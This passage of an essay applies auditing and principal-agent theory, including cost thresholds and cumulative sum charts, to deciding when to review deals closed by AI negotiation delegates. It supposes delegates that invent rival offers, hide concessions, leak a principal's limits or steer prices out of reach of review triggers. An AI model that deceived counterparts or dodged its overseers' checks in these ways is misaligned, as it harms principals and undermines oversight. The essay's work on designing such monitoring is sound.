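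*Moral Hazard and Endogenous Monitoring* (Setty, 2015) covers the easiest case. The agent either works or shirks, and shirking never produces a high result. A high result therefore proves that the agent worked, so the principal pays for a check only after a low one.

A high result usually leaves some doubt, and then the answer depends on the agent's pay. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné generalize Baiman and Demski's main theorem in *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* (2002). They assume that better results are always stronger evidence of effort, as in the "careless" row, and that luck affects the result and the second signal independently. An investigation makes pay depend on that second signal too, so the principal has to compensate a risk-averse agent for the added risk. Two rules that investigate the same share of cases produce evidence with the same variance,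 but the extra risk falls at different points on the pay scale.

For example, suppose the agent's utility is the logarithm of pay, and an investigation moves utility up or down by 0.5 with equal probability. If the agent would otherwise earn $100, the payments that produce this swing are about $165 and $61. They average $113, so the risk costs the principal $13. If the agent would otherwise earn $300, the same swing in utility costs $38. Pay is lower after bad results, so the principal does better to investigate those.

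If the agent is less risk-averse, the cost difference reverses and the principal should investigate good results instead. When relative risk aversion is constant, the principal should investigate good results if its coefficient is below one half and bad results if it is above (logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1). At exactly one half, only the number of investigations matters.

Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, allowed the principal to investigate at random, but found that in a variety of settings the best policy is deterministic and lower-tailed, meaning the principal investigates only if output falls below a critical level. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné's version of the problem shows why randomizing doesn't help. At each result, the principal's gain is the probability of investigating times the net value of doing so, so the principal should always investigate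 when that value is positive and never when it is negative. If the value falls steadily as results improve, the best policy has a single cutoff.

Kim and Suh (1992), in *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard*, found that when the principal can also choose how thorough each investigation is, the best amount to spend on monitoring falls as the result improves, again in a variety of settings.

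Young (1986), in *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, showed that two-tailed investigations can be optimal. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné explain that this can happen when the agent's relative risk aversion is above one half at low pay and below it at high pay. The extra risk then costs the principal least at the two ends, so the principal investigates both. The opposite pattern would favor investigating the middle. They credit Richard Lambert with a second case for two-tailed investigations, in which the result and the second signal are correlated.

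Neither route involves recklessness. The case for reviewing only bad results relies heavily on the assumption that better results are stronger evidence of effort, and that assumption fails when the agent is reckless.

### Reported results and random audits

So far the principal has seen the true result. In Robert Townsend's *Optimal contracts and competitive markets with costly state verification* (1979), only the borrower knows how well a project did, and the lender can verify the borrower's report at a cost. If the lender must either verify a given report for certain or not at all, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender verifies only when the borrower reports being unable to pay it. The lender doesn't need to verify good reports because the borrower owes the same sum for all of them, and so gains nothing by lying about how good the result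 was.

An operator is in the lender's position if it relies on the delegate's report of a price or the delegate's claim that no deal was available. It can avoid most of the problem by taking prices from payment records and offers from the counterpart's messages.

In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png dropped the restriction that verification must happen with certainty and found that random audits do better. If a lie gains $100 and costs the liar $500 when an audit exposes it, any audit probability above 20% makes lying unprofitable on average. Auditing every report would cost up to five times as much without deterring any more lies.

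Jost (1994), in *On the Role of Commitment in a Class of Signaling Problems*, makes a similar argument about effort. In that model a check reveals exactly what the agent did, and pay can't depend on the result. If the principal checked every time, the agent would have more than enough reason to work, so the principal could check less often and save money. The best scheme also pays the agent more when a check confirms the work than when there is no check.

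Random audits do better than fixed rules here but worse in Dye's paper. I think the main difference is how much control the agent has over what sets off an audit. An agent who works less cannot be sure which result will follow, so luck makes audits somewhat random even when the investigation region is fixed. A person who files a report can choose one that no rule will flag. A delegate that can steer its prices into the unreviewed middle is more like the person filing a report. Randomly reviewing a small share of middle results would reduce the benefit of steering and help measure what the triggers miss.

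Random audits deter only if the agent expects them to happen. In Jost's model, once the agent has done the work, checking it is a waste of money, so the principal is tempted to skip the check, and the agent foresees this. If the promise to check isn't binding, the principal has to set pay so that checking costs the same as not checking. *Mediated audits* notes more broadly that much of the auditing literature assumes the principal can commit to a policy, although carrying out the optimal one is usually not in the principal's interest afterwards. An operator can help by making a trigger fire automatically, but a tired reviewer may still close the case after a glance.

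### What a very good deal can hide

In the florist's van example, the benchmark is $10,000 and the standard deviation is $800, so a purchase at $8,000 scores +2.5. The delegate may have found a seller in a hurry, which would be good for the florist. But it may also have invented a rival offer of $7,800 to pressure the seller. The florist would then be responsible for a false statement made on the shop's behalf, and might face a dispute or lose a supplier.

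Or the seller may have typed $8,000 instead of $10,800. If the delegate noticed the slip and hurried to close, the seller may try to undo the deal, and some principals would not want it anyway. The delegate may also have won the discount by conceding other terms, such as giving up the right to return the van or paying in full before seeing proof of ownership. If the expected cost of those concessions is $2,500, the effective price is $10,500 and the score is −0.63. Converting terms into money would reveal this, but only for terms the operator thought to convert.

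A reviewer should therefore check different things in a very good deal than in a bad one, starting with what the delegate told the counterpart and what it conceded besides price. An upper-tail trigger still wouldn't catch the delegate that revealed the florist's limit to the emigrating seller, because that deal scored +0.6, well inside the normal range.

Another argument for reviewing good results concerns incentives. When one of an agent's tasks is easy to measure and another is not, strong rewards for the first lead the agent to neglect the second. Sinclair-Desgagné (1999), in *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies*, proposes appraising the hard-to-measure task only when the agent has done well on the easy-to-measure one. Sinclair-Desgagné (2001), in *Incentives in Common Agency*, explains how this works when two principals each care about a different task. The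 agent expects to gain from an appraisal, and working harder on the easy-to-measure task makes one more likely. But the agent gains only if it has also done well on the hard-to-measure task, so effort on one task makes effort on the other more worthwhile.

For a human buyer, the visible task might be getting a low price and the hidden task might be honesty toward sellers. The scheme works only if the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as pay rises, because otherwise the principal has to pay too much to make the appraisal attractive. *Principles versus principal* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2020) adds clawbacks, which take back money if the appraisal goes badly.

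The best-known human example of a good result that deserved more suspicion comes from Barings bank. The official account is the 1995 report by the Board of Banking Supervision, which advised the Bank of England. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, was supposed to be profiting from small price differences between exchanges, at little risk to the bank. He reported a profit of £28.5 million for 1994, but he had lost £185 million and hidden it in account 88888. By the time the bank collapsed in February 1995, the losses had reached £827 million.

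The report criticized managers for not asking how such a low-risk business could make so much money. A deal score would have had the same problem if its benchmark came from Leeson's own figures, but a benchmark based on what that kind of trading normally earns would have put the profits far into the upper tail. Townsend's lender can ignore a good report because cash comes with it, but at Barings, London was sending Singapore hundreds of millions of pounds to support the trading.

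Barings sent internal auditors to Singapore in the summer of 1994, partly to find out whether Leeson was breaking rules to earn his profits. They missed the hidden account, but they saw that Leeson ran both the trading and the office that recorded it, and recommended separating the two. He still controlled both when the bank failed. An upper-tail trigger would have correctly prompted a review in this case, but the review would not have helped.

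### When the agent has no pay

In the classic models, an audit works through the agent's pay. The principal sets terms under which the agent chooses to work, so the principal already knows what an investigation of effort would find. The audit is still worth buying because it provides a second signal on which pay can depend. A delegate has no pay and no aversion to losing it, so the reasoning about where on the pay scale it costs least to add risk does not apply. Dye's result therefore can't justify reviewing only a delegate's bad outcomes without some further argument.

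The company that provides the delegate does have money at stake. It chooses the model and pays for the searches, and it often charges a fixed fee. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates Bengt Holmström's result that someone who bears the full cost of effort but gets only a share of the return will tend to do too little. Under a fixed fee, the provider gains nothing from a better price except any repeat business it brings.

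A contractual penalty for each faulty deal could supply the missing incentive. Suppose the provider saves $2 per deal by cutting searches, which makes the delegate careless. In the three-result example, a lower-tail trigger sends half of careless deals to review, so a penalty above $4 removes the gain if reviewers always recognize the fault. If they recognize it only half the time, the penalty must exceed $8. But if the provider also earns a share of any savings the delegate negotiates, it has a reason to make the delegate reckless, because it profits from the high results and the trigger never sends those to review.

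A review team may also be too small to deter violations. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that decides in each period whether to break a rule. If the inspector has too little capacity to reach a threshold audit rate, the firm's best choice is to break the rule. An operator with two reviewers and a million deals could easily be in that position, and would have to raise the penalty or concentrate reviews on fewer kinds of deal.

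A large provider will be nearly indifferent to the risk of losing a few dollars to a penalty, so risk aversion gives it little reason to prefer one tail over the other. Review can still improve its incentives. Budde (2007), in *Variance analysis and linear contracts in agencies with distorted performance measures*, shows this for a risk-neutral agent whose measured result differs from what the principal wants. In one example, the measured result responds most strongly to effort in the conditions where effort is most valuable. Paying on that result alone can still lose nearly a quarter of the achievable surplus, because an incentive strong enough to make the agent respond to conditions also makes it work too hard overall. Adding a measure of effort to the contract recovers the whole loss. However, Budde's principal observes effort every time, while a triggered review would reveal it only in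 selected cases.

An operator or provider can also use the findings in training, by reducing the model's reward for deals that reviewers fault. This resembles pay, but a training reward is only a number and costs nothing to give. Standard methods also aim for the highest average reward, so there is no risk premium to save. Sinclair-Desgagné's link between tasks does carry over. A training run that rewards low purchase prices could check the messages behind each unusually low price and withhold the reward if the delegate lied. Without that check, training would strengthen whichever lies worked. Even with it, training could still strengthen lies that the reviewer misses.

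None of this affects a deployed model whose weights are fixed. Its operator can only replace it or change its instructions. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) argues that firms should hire managers whose own preferences lean toward what the firm measures poorly, and can then offer strong rewards for the rest. The equivalent would be to choose a delegate with a record of honesty and then instruct it to bargain hard on price. The operator can only know which delegate has that record if someone has reviewed deals that looked good.

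A review may provide more useful information about a delegate than about a human agent. The same model and instructions may handle thousands of deals, so a fault found in one log is probably present in many others, and one correction can fix them all. This is a reason to review some good results early, even where reviewing all of them would be wasteful. In the example, 25 of the 300 high results are reckless. An operator who reviews 20 of the 300 at random has a better than 80% chance of finding at least one reckless result. If all 20 are clean, the operator can review fewer high results until the model or its instructions change.

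## Setting the threshold for a single deal

The threshold of −1.5 in the van example was arbitrary. To choose a better one, an operator has to compare the cost of a review with the loss the review is likely to recover or prevent.

### The rule

Let *p* be the probability that a deal is faulty, given its deal score. A review costs *c*. It saves *V* if the deal is faulty and nothing if the deal is sound. The expected gain from a review is therefore *pV* − *c*, so the operator should review the deal when *p* is greater than *c*/*V*. For example, if a review costs $20 and catching a fault saves $400, the operator should review any deal with more than a 5% chance of being faulty.

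*V* can differ a lot from the loss on the deal. If a dealer won't refund an overpayment, the review recovers none of it. But the operator may then correct the delegate's instructions and prevent the same loss on later deals, and *V* should include those savings.

The screen produces a score and not a probability, so the operator needs Bayes' rule to convert one into the other. The odds that a deal is faulty equal the odds before anyone saw the score, multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio (faulty to sound). If the base rate is *b*, a review pays when

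likelihood ratio > (1 − *b*)/*b* × *c*/(*V* − *c*).

The term (1 − *b*)/*b* is the number of sound deals for each faulty one, and *c*/(*V* − *c*) is the cutoff *c*/*V* expressed as odds. With a base rate of 2%, the right-hand side is 49 × 20/380, or 2.58. The formula applies to good results as well as bad ones, so it also covers the two-tailed triggers that suit reckless delegates.

### Its origin in cost accounting

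Factory accountants worked out this rule decades ago. They compare what a job cost with what it should have cost, and call the difference a cost variance. A large variance may come from a correctable fault, or from chance, in which case an investigation is wasted.

Koehler, in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*, reports that accountants typically investigated variances above a percentage, commonly 10%, that they had chosen by intuition, judgment and experience. Other writers borrowed the quality-control rule of investigating any result more than two or three standard deviations from the mean. Duvall (1967), in *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances*, objected that such procedures did not explicitly consider the costs or benefits of an investigation.

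Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke (1961) had already included both in *A use of probability and statistics in performance evaluation*. Their manager investigates if *C* < (1 − *p*)*L*, where *C* is the cost of investigating, *L* is the benefit of correcting a fault, and *p* is the probability that the process is working properly. This is the rule above, except that *p* has the opposite meaning.

*Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances and Their Effects* (Gribbin, 1989) covers the later history. In 1969 Dyckman criticized the 1961 rule for ignoring what experienced managers know about the base rate, or how often processes go wrong. Kaplan's model of the same year also allowed for future investigations, but it required much more computation. Dittman and Prakash then reduced the problem to a single critical cost, above which the manager investigates, and lost very little by doing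 so.

Doctors use similar reasoning. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. Suspending a delegate before anyone has read its log would be the equivalent of treating without testing. A price alone will rarely justify that, as the next example shows.

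### Ten thousand deals

Suppose a delegate closes 10,000 deals, of which 200 (2%) are faulty. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for sound deals and −1.5 for faulty ones. A review costs $20, always detects a fault, and saves $400 when it finds one.

For these two curves, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a score *s* is −1.5*s* − 1.125. Setting that equal to the logarithm of 2.58, which is 0.947, gives *s* = −1.38.

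| Threshold | Reviews | Faults caught | Missed failures | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 285 | 62 | 138 | 223 | 22% | $19,000 |
| −1.5 | 755 | 100 | 100 | 655 | 13% | $24,900 |
| −1.38 | 928 | 109 | 91 | 819 | 12% | $25,200 |
| −1 | 1,693 | 138 | 62 | 1,555 | 8% | $21,500 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 200 | 0 | 9,800 | 2% | −$120,000 |

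At the best threshold, reviewers find nothing wrong in 88% of the deals they open, and the screen misses almost half the faults. Moving the threshold to improve either figure would lose money. A threshold of −1 would add about 765 reviews costing $15,300, but these would find only 29 more faults, worth $11,600. A threshold of −2 would save $12,900 on reviews but miss another $19,100 worth of faults.

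A review pays for itself when the deal has at least a 5% chance of being faulty. A deal right at the threshold has exactly that chance, and deals just above it have less, so loosening the threshold would add reviews that don't pay for themselves. This is true even when the positive predictive value is 12%, because that figure is an average over all the flagged deals, including some with terrible scores.

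The used-car deal that scored −2.63 is well past the threshold. That score is about 17 times as likely from a faulty deal as from a sound one, but sound deals outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1, so the chance that this deal is faulty is about 25%. It warrants a review, though reviewers should expect to clear the delegate in about three out of four deals with this score. A fault would be as likely as not at a score of about −3.34.

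Some common ways of choosing a cutoff ignore costs. The Youden index, for example, picks the cutoff that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Here that cutoff is −0.75, where the net gain is about $14,400. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), on inspecting structures without damaging them, also finds that the cutoff with the lowest expected cost differs from the Youden cutoff. In its worked example, a cutoff taken from earlier literature led to an expected cost of €1.9 million, 34% more than the best cutoff did.

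The threshold does not need to be exact, since any value between −1.6 and −1.2 comes within $1,000 of the best result. This may explain why elaborate models have not beaten simple ones by much. Gribbin describes a 1976 simulation by Magee in which Kaplan's model had the lowest total cost, but not by a large margin over the simple rule of investigating every variance more than two standard deviations above standard. In a field experiment by Jacobs two years later, no model was consistently the best.

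### When the inputs change

| Change | Cutoff for *p* | Threshold | Share of deals reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | −1.38 | 9% |
| Base rate of 1% | 5% | −1.85 | 4% |
| Caught fault worth $4,000 | 0.5% | +0.18 | 58% |
| Review costs $2 | 0.5% | +0.18 | 58% |

Only the ratio of the stake to the cost of a review matters, so a tenfold rise in the stake has the same effect on the threshold as a tenfold fall in the cost. In both cases the operator should review more than half of all deals, including many with prices slightly better than the benchmark.

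The operator usually doesn't know the base rate at first. Suppose it assumes 2%, which gives a threshold of −1.38. That threshold gains $4,200 of a possible $7,400 if the true rate is 1%, and $67,100 of a possible $75,000 if the true rate is 4%. Because it still gains money in both cases, a rough guess is good enough to start with, and the operator can improve it later with a random sample of deals.

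The 2% guess could also be far off. Even the best model in Liu's test breached a duty in 18% of its agreements. With that base rate and the same curves and costs, the threshold would be +0.20 and the operator would review about two-thirds of all deals. Triggers save a lot of work only when faults are fairly rare or reviews are expensive.

The curves are also a guess. Gribbin tested weekly labor cost variances from 14 departments of a manufacturing plant. The data departed from a normal curve in about a third of the departments when the variances were in dollars, and in 12 of the 14 when they were percentages. In Gribbin's simulations, wrongly assuming a normal curve added little cost. In one of the worse cases, it raised a year's costs from $319 to $330. Using the wrong standard deviation raised costs much more. In one case, assuming 30 when the true value was 10 raised the cost from $121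 to $238. An operator with limited time should therefore work on estimating the standard deviation before the shape of the curve.

#### Separate thresholds for different stakes

Using one threshold for every deal leads to too many reviews of small purchases and too few of large ones. A $20 review of the paper order that lost $12 would cost more than it could save, even if the operator were certain of a fault, unless correcting the fault would protect later orders. For a car, where catching a fault might be worth thousands of dollars, a mildly poor score is enough to justify a review.

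*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from outside commerce. A model predicts each day whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, and an expert can check the prediction. The paper assumes that a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a check, and that a false alarm costs three times as much as a check. If the expert never errs, a prediction of "safe" is worth checking when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "too warm" is worth checking only when that chance is above 33%.

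Such low cutoffs are hard to apply accurately. Yu and colleagues built a risk model from six kinds of signal, and it ranked the predictor's errors slightly better than the predictor's own confidence did. Yet decisions based on it led to a higher loss, 0.567 review units a day against 0.416. The model had to separate risks above 1% from those below it after training on only 1,195 days. An operator with very high stakes has the same difficulty, because the decision depends on whether the chance of fault is 0.3% or 0.7%, and past deals may contain only a handful of faults.

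For conditions unlike any in the training data, Yu and colleagues assume at least a 50% chance of error, which normally means a review. When they applied the predictor to ten other river stations, this rule flagged every day. The policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten, but only if reviewers were perfect and unlimited in number. An operator could make the same assumption about a delegate's first few deals in a new kind of goods, until it has enough results to build a benchmark.

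#### A fixed number of reviewers

If the operator has staff for only 300 reviews, not 928, it should rank deals by expected gain, *pV* − *c*, and review from the top until it has done 300 reviews or the gain reaches zero. Yu and colleagues prove that this is the best use of a limited budget, and that each extra review adds no more gain than the one before it.

If finding any fault is worth $400, the ranking follows the deal score and the threshold becomes about −1.98. A deal at that score has an 11% chance of being faulty, so the next review in line is worth about $45, and the operator could pay an outside reviewer up to that amount.

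When stakes differ, a worse score no longer means a higher expected gain from review. A deal scoring −2.63 has an expected gain of about $5 if a caught fault is worth $100, while a deal scoring −1 has an expected gain of about $95 if a caught fault is worth $4,000. A team that reviewed the worst scores first would review the $5 deal before the $95 one.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers miss faults and sometimes find fault with a sound deal. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends recording the two errors separately and not treating a human check as proof of safety.

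Let *h* be the share of faulty deals that a reviewer recognizes, *f* the share of sound deals that the reviewer wrongly faults, and *D* the cost of a wrong finding, perhaps because the operator "corrects" a delegate that was working well. A review then pays when

*p* > (*c* + *fD*)/(*hV* + *fD*).

With *h* = 80%, *f* = 5% and *D* = $100, the cutoff for *p* rises from 5% to 7.7% and the threshold moves from −1.38 to −1.69. The operator reviews 533 deals, catches 68 faults and gains about $14,300, compared with $25,200 with perfect reviewers. The operator therefore does best to review fewer deals when reviewers are less accurate, although the natural reaction to a missed fault is to order more reviews.

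Yu and colleagues show that reviews raise overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the automatic decision would have been on the same cases. In their river data, the predicted break-even accuracy for a reviewer was about 93%, and the measured one was between 90% and 95%. In the 10,000-deal example, leaving every flagged deal alone would be right 88% of the time, so a reviewer who is right 85% of the time would make more errors than having no reviewer. Such a reviewer could still be worth having if the faults caught are expensive and the wrong findings are harmless, which is why the formula above has a separate cost for each.

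### Cheap automated first reviews

The case for triggers depends on reviews being expensive. If a $2 review were as good as the $20 one, reviewing everything would gain $60,000, and the best threshold would raise that only to $64,700. At 20 cents a review, the best threshold would add about $30 to a gain of $78,000, too little to justify building a screen.

Language models can already read logs at such prices. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models judge 305 runs by agents operating desktop computers. The runs averaged 55 steps, each with a screenshot. Judging all 305 runs cost $9.53 to $249.60, or 3 to 82 cents per run, depending on the model and its settings. Human annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per run.

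A negotiation log is mostly text, so it would probably cost less to review. In *MCAIR* (2026), a language-model judge used an average of 1,160 tokens (word fragments) per episode when given only the final answer and about 5,000 when given everything. The calls took one to three seconds. Reviewing the whole process took four to five times as many tokens as reviewing the result, but both amounts are tiny.

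The remaining argument for triggers is that automated reviewers are less accurate than humans. The strongest automated judge in Wang and colleagues' test was right 94% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, nearly as often as a human. It was much worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, scoring 62 out of 100 where humans scored 92. Negotiation reviewers constantly face a similar question when they judge whether a better price was available.

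An automated reviewer can be right about most of the deals it approves and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general language models judged 292 runs by web agents. When they called a run successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognized only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. If they treated sound deals the same way, they would flag between 3,400 and 6,400 of the 9,800 in the example. Having people review those deals at $20 each would cost $69,000 to $127,000, while catching all 200 faults would be worth $80,000.

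*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured both kinds of error on a simulated refund desk, using Qwen2.5-14B, a small and now old model. Mohammadi planted one fault in each of 300 runs and left another 100 clean. When told to check every step, the model caught 86% of the faults and flagged none of the clean runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. However, it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises planted in final replies. An even smaller model caught 99% of the faults, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

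Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. When Qwen2.5-14B itself ran the refund desk, a set of fixed rules found 13 faulty runs out of 60. Given the same step-by-step instructions, the model flagged 6 of those 13 and 4 of the other 47.

These two sets of figures can represent a strong and a weak automated reviewer in the 10,000-deal example. The strong one catches 86% of faults and wrongly flags 3.6% of sound deals, while the weak one catches 46% and wrongly flags 8.5%. Each reads every log, and a perfect $20 reviewer then checks the deals it selects. The last column excludes the cost of the automated reading, which would be $300 to $8,200 at the prices in *OSWorld-Pro*.

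| What selects deals for the $20 review | Reviews | Faults caught | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal score alone | 928 | 109 | $25,200 |
| Weak automated reviewer alone | 926 | 92 | $18,400 |
| Weak automated reviewer and deal score | 830 | 126 | $33,900 |
| Strong automated reviewer alone | 524 | 171 | $58,100 |
| Strong automated reviewer and deal score | 481 | 173 | $59,500 |

The operator combines the two signals by multiplying their likelihood ratios. This assumes that the automated reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the price, which is optimistic if a bad price makes the reviewer more likely to flag a deal. With the weak reviewer, a flagged deal goes to a human if its score is below about −0.25, and an unflagged one only if its score is below about −1.7.

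The deal score adds $15,500 to the weak reviewer's result and only $1,400 to the strong reviewer's. I therefore expect price triggers to matter less as automated reviewers improve, and to stay useful longest for faults that those reviewers tend to miss. Current models are much stronger than Qwen2.5-14B, but an operator should still test its own reviewer on both clean logs and logs with known faults.

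The operator also needs a process that acts on the automated reviewer's findings. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic quality gate flagged nothing. But in a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the customer's cart or the order confirmation. The model's scoring form had no category for such problems, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice", and the gate did not use the scores.

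Another mistake is to tell the automated reviewer how large the loss from an error would be. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that an accurate probability serves every operator, whatever the ratio of losses, so the reviewer needs only to estimate *p*. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four language-model code reviewers gave less useful probabilities when the prompt set the loss from an error at 10 than when it set equal losses. Applying the same cutoff to the probabilities from the equal-loss prompt reduced losses for all four. The improved policy was still of little use because it approved at most 2.25% of the code, but operators can easily copy the method by asking for the probability first and then applying the threshold in ordinary software.

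### Harms that money does not measure

Some faults have nothing to do with price. If a delegate hands over its principal's passport number in one deal out of 50, and those deals have the same distribution of scores as the others, the likelihood ratio is 1 at every score. Under the rule, either every deal is then worth reviewing or none is. If a review costs $20, reviewing every deal is worthwhile when preventing the harm from one disclosure is worth more than $1,000. Searching the messages for identity numbers would be far cheaper.

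Any threshold implies a dollar value for catching a fault such as a lie or a breach of privacy, though many operators will be reluctant to name one. In the 10,000-deal example, reviewing only deals below −2 implies that a caught fault is worth about $170, while reviewing all deals below −1 implies about $690.

An operator could instead decide how many faults it is willing to miss and work out what that costs. Missing no more than 20 of the 200 requires a threshold of about −0.22 and about 4,230 reviews. This catches 71 more faults than the threshold of −1.38 and costs $66,000 more, or about $940 per additional fault. It is easier for a principal to decide whether catching another fault is worth that much than to put a dollar value on a broken confidence in the abstract.

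The threshold also depends on whose losses *V* counts. If the operator bears the whole cost of reviews but only a quarter of the loss from a fault, it will set *V* at $100, which gives a threshold of −2.42. It will then review about 112 deals and catch 36 faults, while the principal would want it to review 928 deals and catch 109. The operator can follow the rule perfectly and still leave the principal badly protected, so the contract should state whose losses count in *V*.

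For the worst harms, an absolute limit is simpler. Lonkar proposes that software for reading financial documents should fail if its error rate on critical items, such as amounts and account identifiers, exceeds a set limit, however good its average. Lonkar also wants those limits fixed before anyone sees the test results. An operator should fix *V* in advance too, because it is tempting to undervalue faults once the number of reviews has become a burden.

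## Triggering a review on a run of deals

A threshold for single deals is poor at catching a small loss that recurs in every deal. Suppose a delegate overpays by 2%, roughly what buyers on weaker models lost in Zhu and colleagues' test, on goods whose prices vary by 5% around the benchmark. Its scores center on −0.4 instead of 0. The threshold of −1.38 from the 10,000-deal example flags about 16% of its deals, against 8% of a sound delegate's, so about half of its flags would have come up without the overpayment. A reviewer who opens one of the flagged logs finds a price that is bad mostly because of luck. If the principal spends $5 million a year through this delegate, the overpayment costs about $100,000 a year.

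### Averaging over 39 deals

Luck tends to cancel out over many deals, and a steady loss does not. If scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. An operator willing to flag a sound delegate 5% of the time would set the cutoff for the average at −1.645/√*n*, because a normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. The operator also wants an 80% chance of catching the delegate that overpays by 2%. For that, the cutoff has to sit 0.842 standard deviations above that delegate's mean of −0.4:

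−1.645/√*n* = −0.4 + 0.842/√*n*

This gives √*n* = 2.487/0.4 = 6.22, so *n* rounds up to 39 deals. The cutoff for 39 deals is an average score of −0.26, which corresponds to an average overpayment of 1.3%.

Halving the overpayment quadruples the number of deals needed to detect it. A 1% overpayment takes 155 deals, while a 4% overpayment takes 10. The $200 overpayment on the florist's van is a quarter of a standard deviation, so detecting it takes 99 vans. No florist will buy that many, but a company that supplies delegates to hundreds of florists could pool the data from their purchases.

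Averaging over many deals doesn't cancel out an error in the benchmark they share. If the benchmark is 1% too low, a sound delegate's scores average −0.2, and the 39-deal test flags that delegate 35% of the time. Even an unbiased benchmark, if estimated from 50 past sales, has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, nearly as large as the 39-deal average's 0.16. A pooled trigger therefore needs a more accurate benchmark than a single-deal trigger.

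Luck that affects many deals at once causes a similar problem. When the courier firm was buying every van in the county, all the van scores fell together. A correlation of only 0.05 between every pair of scores raises the false-alarm rate of the 39-deal test from 5% to about 17%.

### The cumulative sum chart

Fixed batches work badly when a fault starts partway through one. If the delegate starts overpaying at the 20th of 39 deals, the chance of catching it in that batch drops from 80% to 36%. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total that discards old good results, so the operator doesn't have to know when the fault began.

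The total starts at zero. After each deal, the operator subtracts the deal score from the total, so a bad score raises it, and then subtracts a small allowance. The usual allowance is half the shift the operator wants to detect, which here is 0.2. If the total drops below zero, the operator resets it to zero. When it reaches a chosen limit, a review begins and the total restarts.

| Deal | Deal score | Calculation | Total |
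|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | +0.6 | 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.2 | 0 + 1.2 − 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | −1.1 | 1.2 + 1.1 − 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 7 | +0.3 | 2.1 − 0.3 − 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | −1.3 | 1.6 + 1.3 − 0.2 | 2.7 |

None of these deals is bad enough to cross −1.38, but the total is climbing. On average, the total falls by 0.2 per deal with a sound delegate, and keeps returning to zero, but rises by 0.2 per deal with the delegate that overpays by 2%.

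A higher limit reduces false alarms but slows detection. A standard approximation for the average number of deals before the total reaches the limit is (e^(−2*db*) + 2*db* − 1)/(2*d*²). Here *d* is the drift per deal (−0.2 for the sound delegate, +0.2 for the other) and *b* is the limit plus 1.166.

| Limit | Deals between false alarms | Deals to detect a 2% overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 104 | 19 |
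| 8 | 430 | 34 |
| 12 | 2,340 | 53 |

Any test repeated often enough will eventually flag a sound delegate. If an operator applies the 39-deal test to 20 separate batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The chart has the same weakness, but the operator can control how often false alarms occur by setting its limit. An operator with one chart for each of 50 kinds of goods, each covering 430 deals a year, should expect about 50 false alarms a year with a limit of 8. A limit of 12 reduces that to about nine but delays detection by some 20 deals.

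A pooled alarm doesn't identify which deals were bad, so the reviewer should read several logs from the run. If half the logs in the run show the fault, a random sample of five will include at least one of them 97% of the time.

### Copies of the same model

One human buyer might take a year to make 39 purchases, and pooling the purchases of 39 different buyers measures only their average skill. Copies of a model with the same instructions share the same habits, so 39 deals they make for 39 principals are close to 39 samples of a single negotiator. A large provider could collect them in minutes.

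Deals made before a model update should not be pooled with later ones, because a different negotiator made them. The operator should record the model version and instructions with every deal and start a new chart when either changes. This can make pooling useless for a small firm. If the firm completes only 30 deals between model updates, no version reaches 39 deals.

Pooling different kinds of deals can also weaken the test. If the delegate overpays by 2% on only a third of its deals, such as those for used equipment, the average shift drops to 0.13 and the operator needs 348 deals to detect it. With a separate chart for used equipment, the operator would need 39 deals of that kind, or about 117 in all. But each extra chart adds false alarms, so the operator should split the pool only where it has some reason to expect the delegate to behave differently.

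### How transplant programs come under review

The closest working precedent is the oversight of US organ transplant programs, where poor survival figures lead to a review by peers. A program is one hospital's service for one organ. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (the registry) analyzes the results, and the Membership and Professional Standards Committee (the committee) of the national transplant network decides how to respond.

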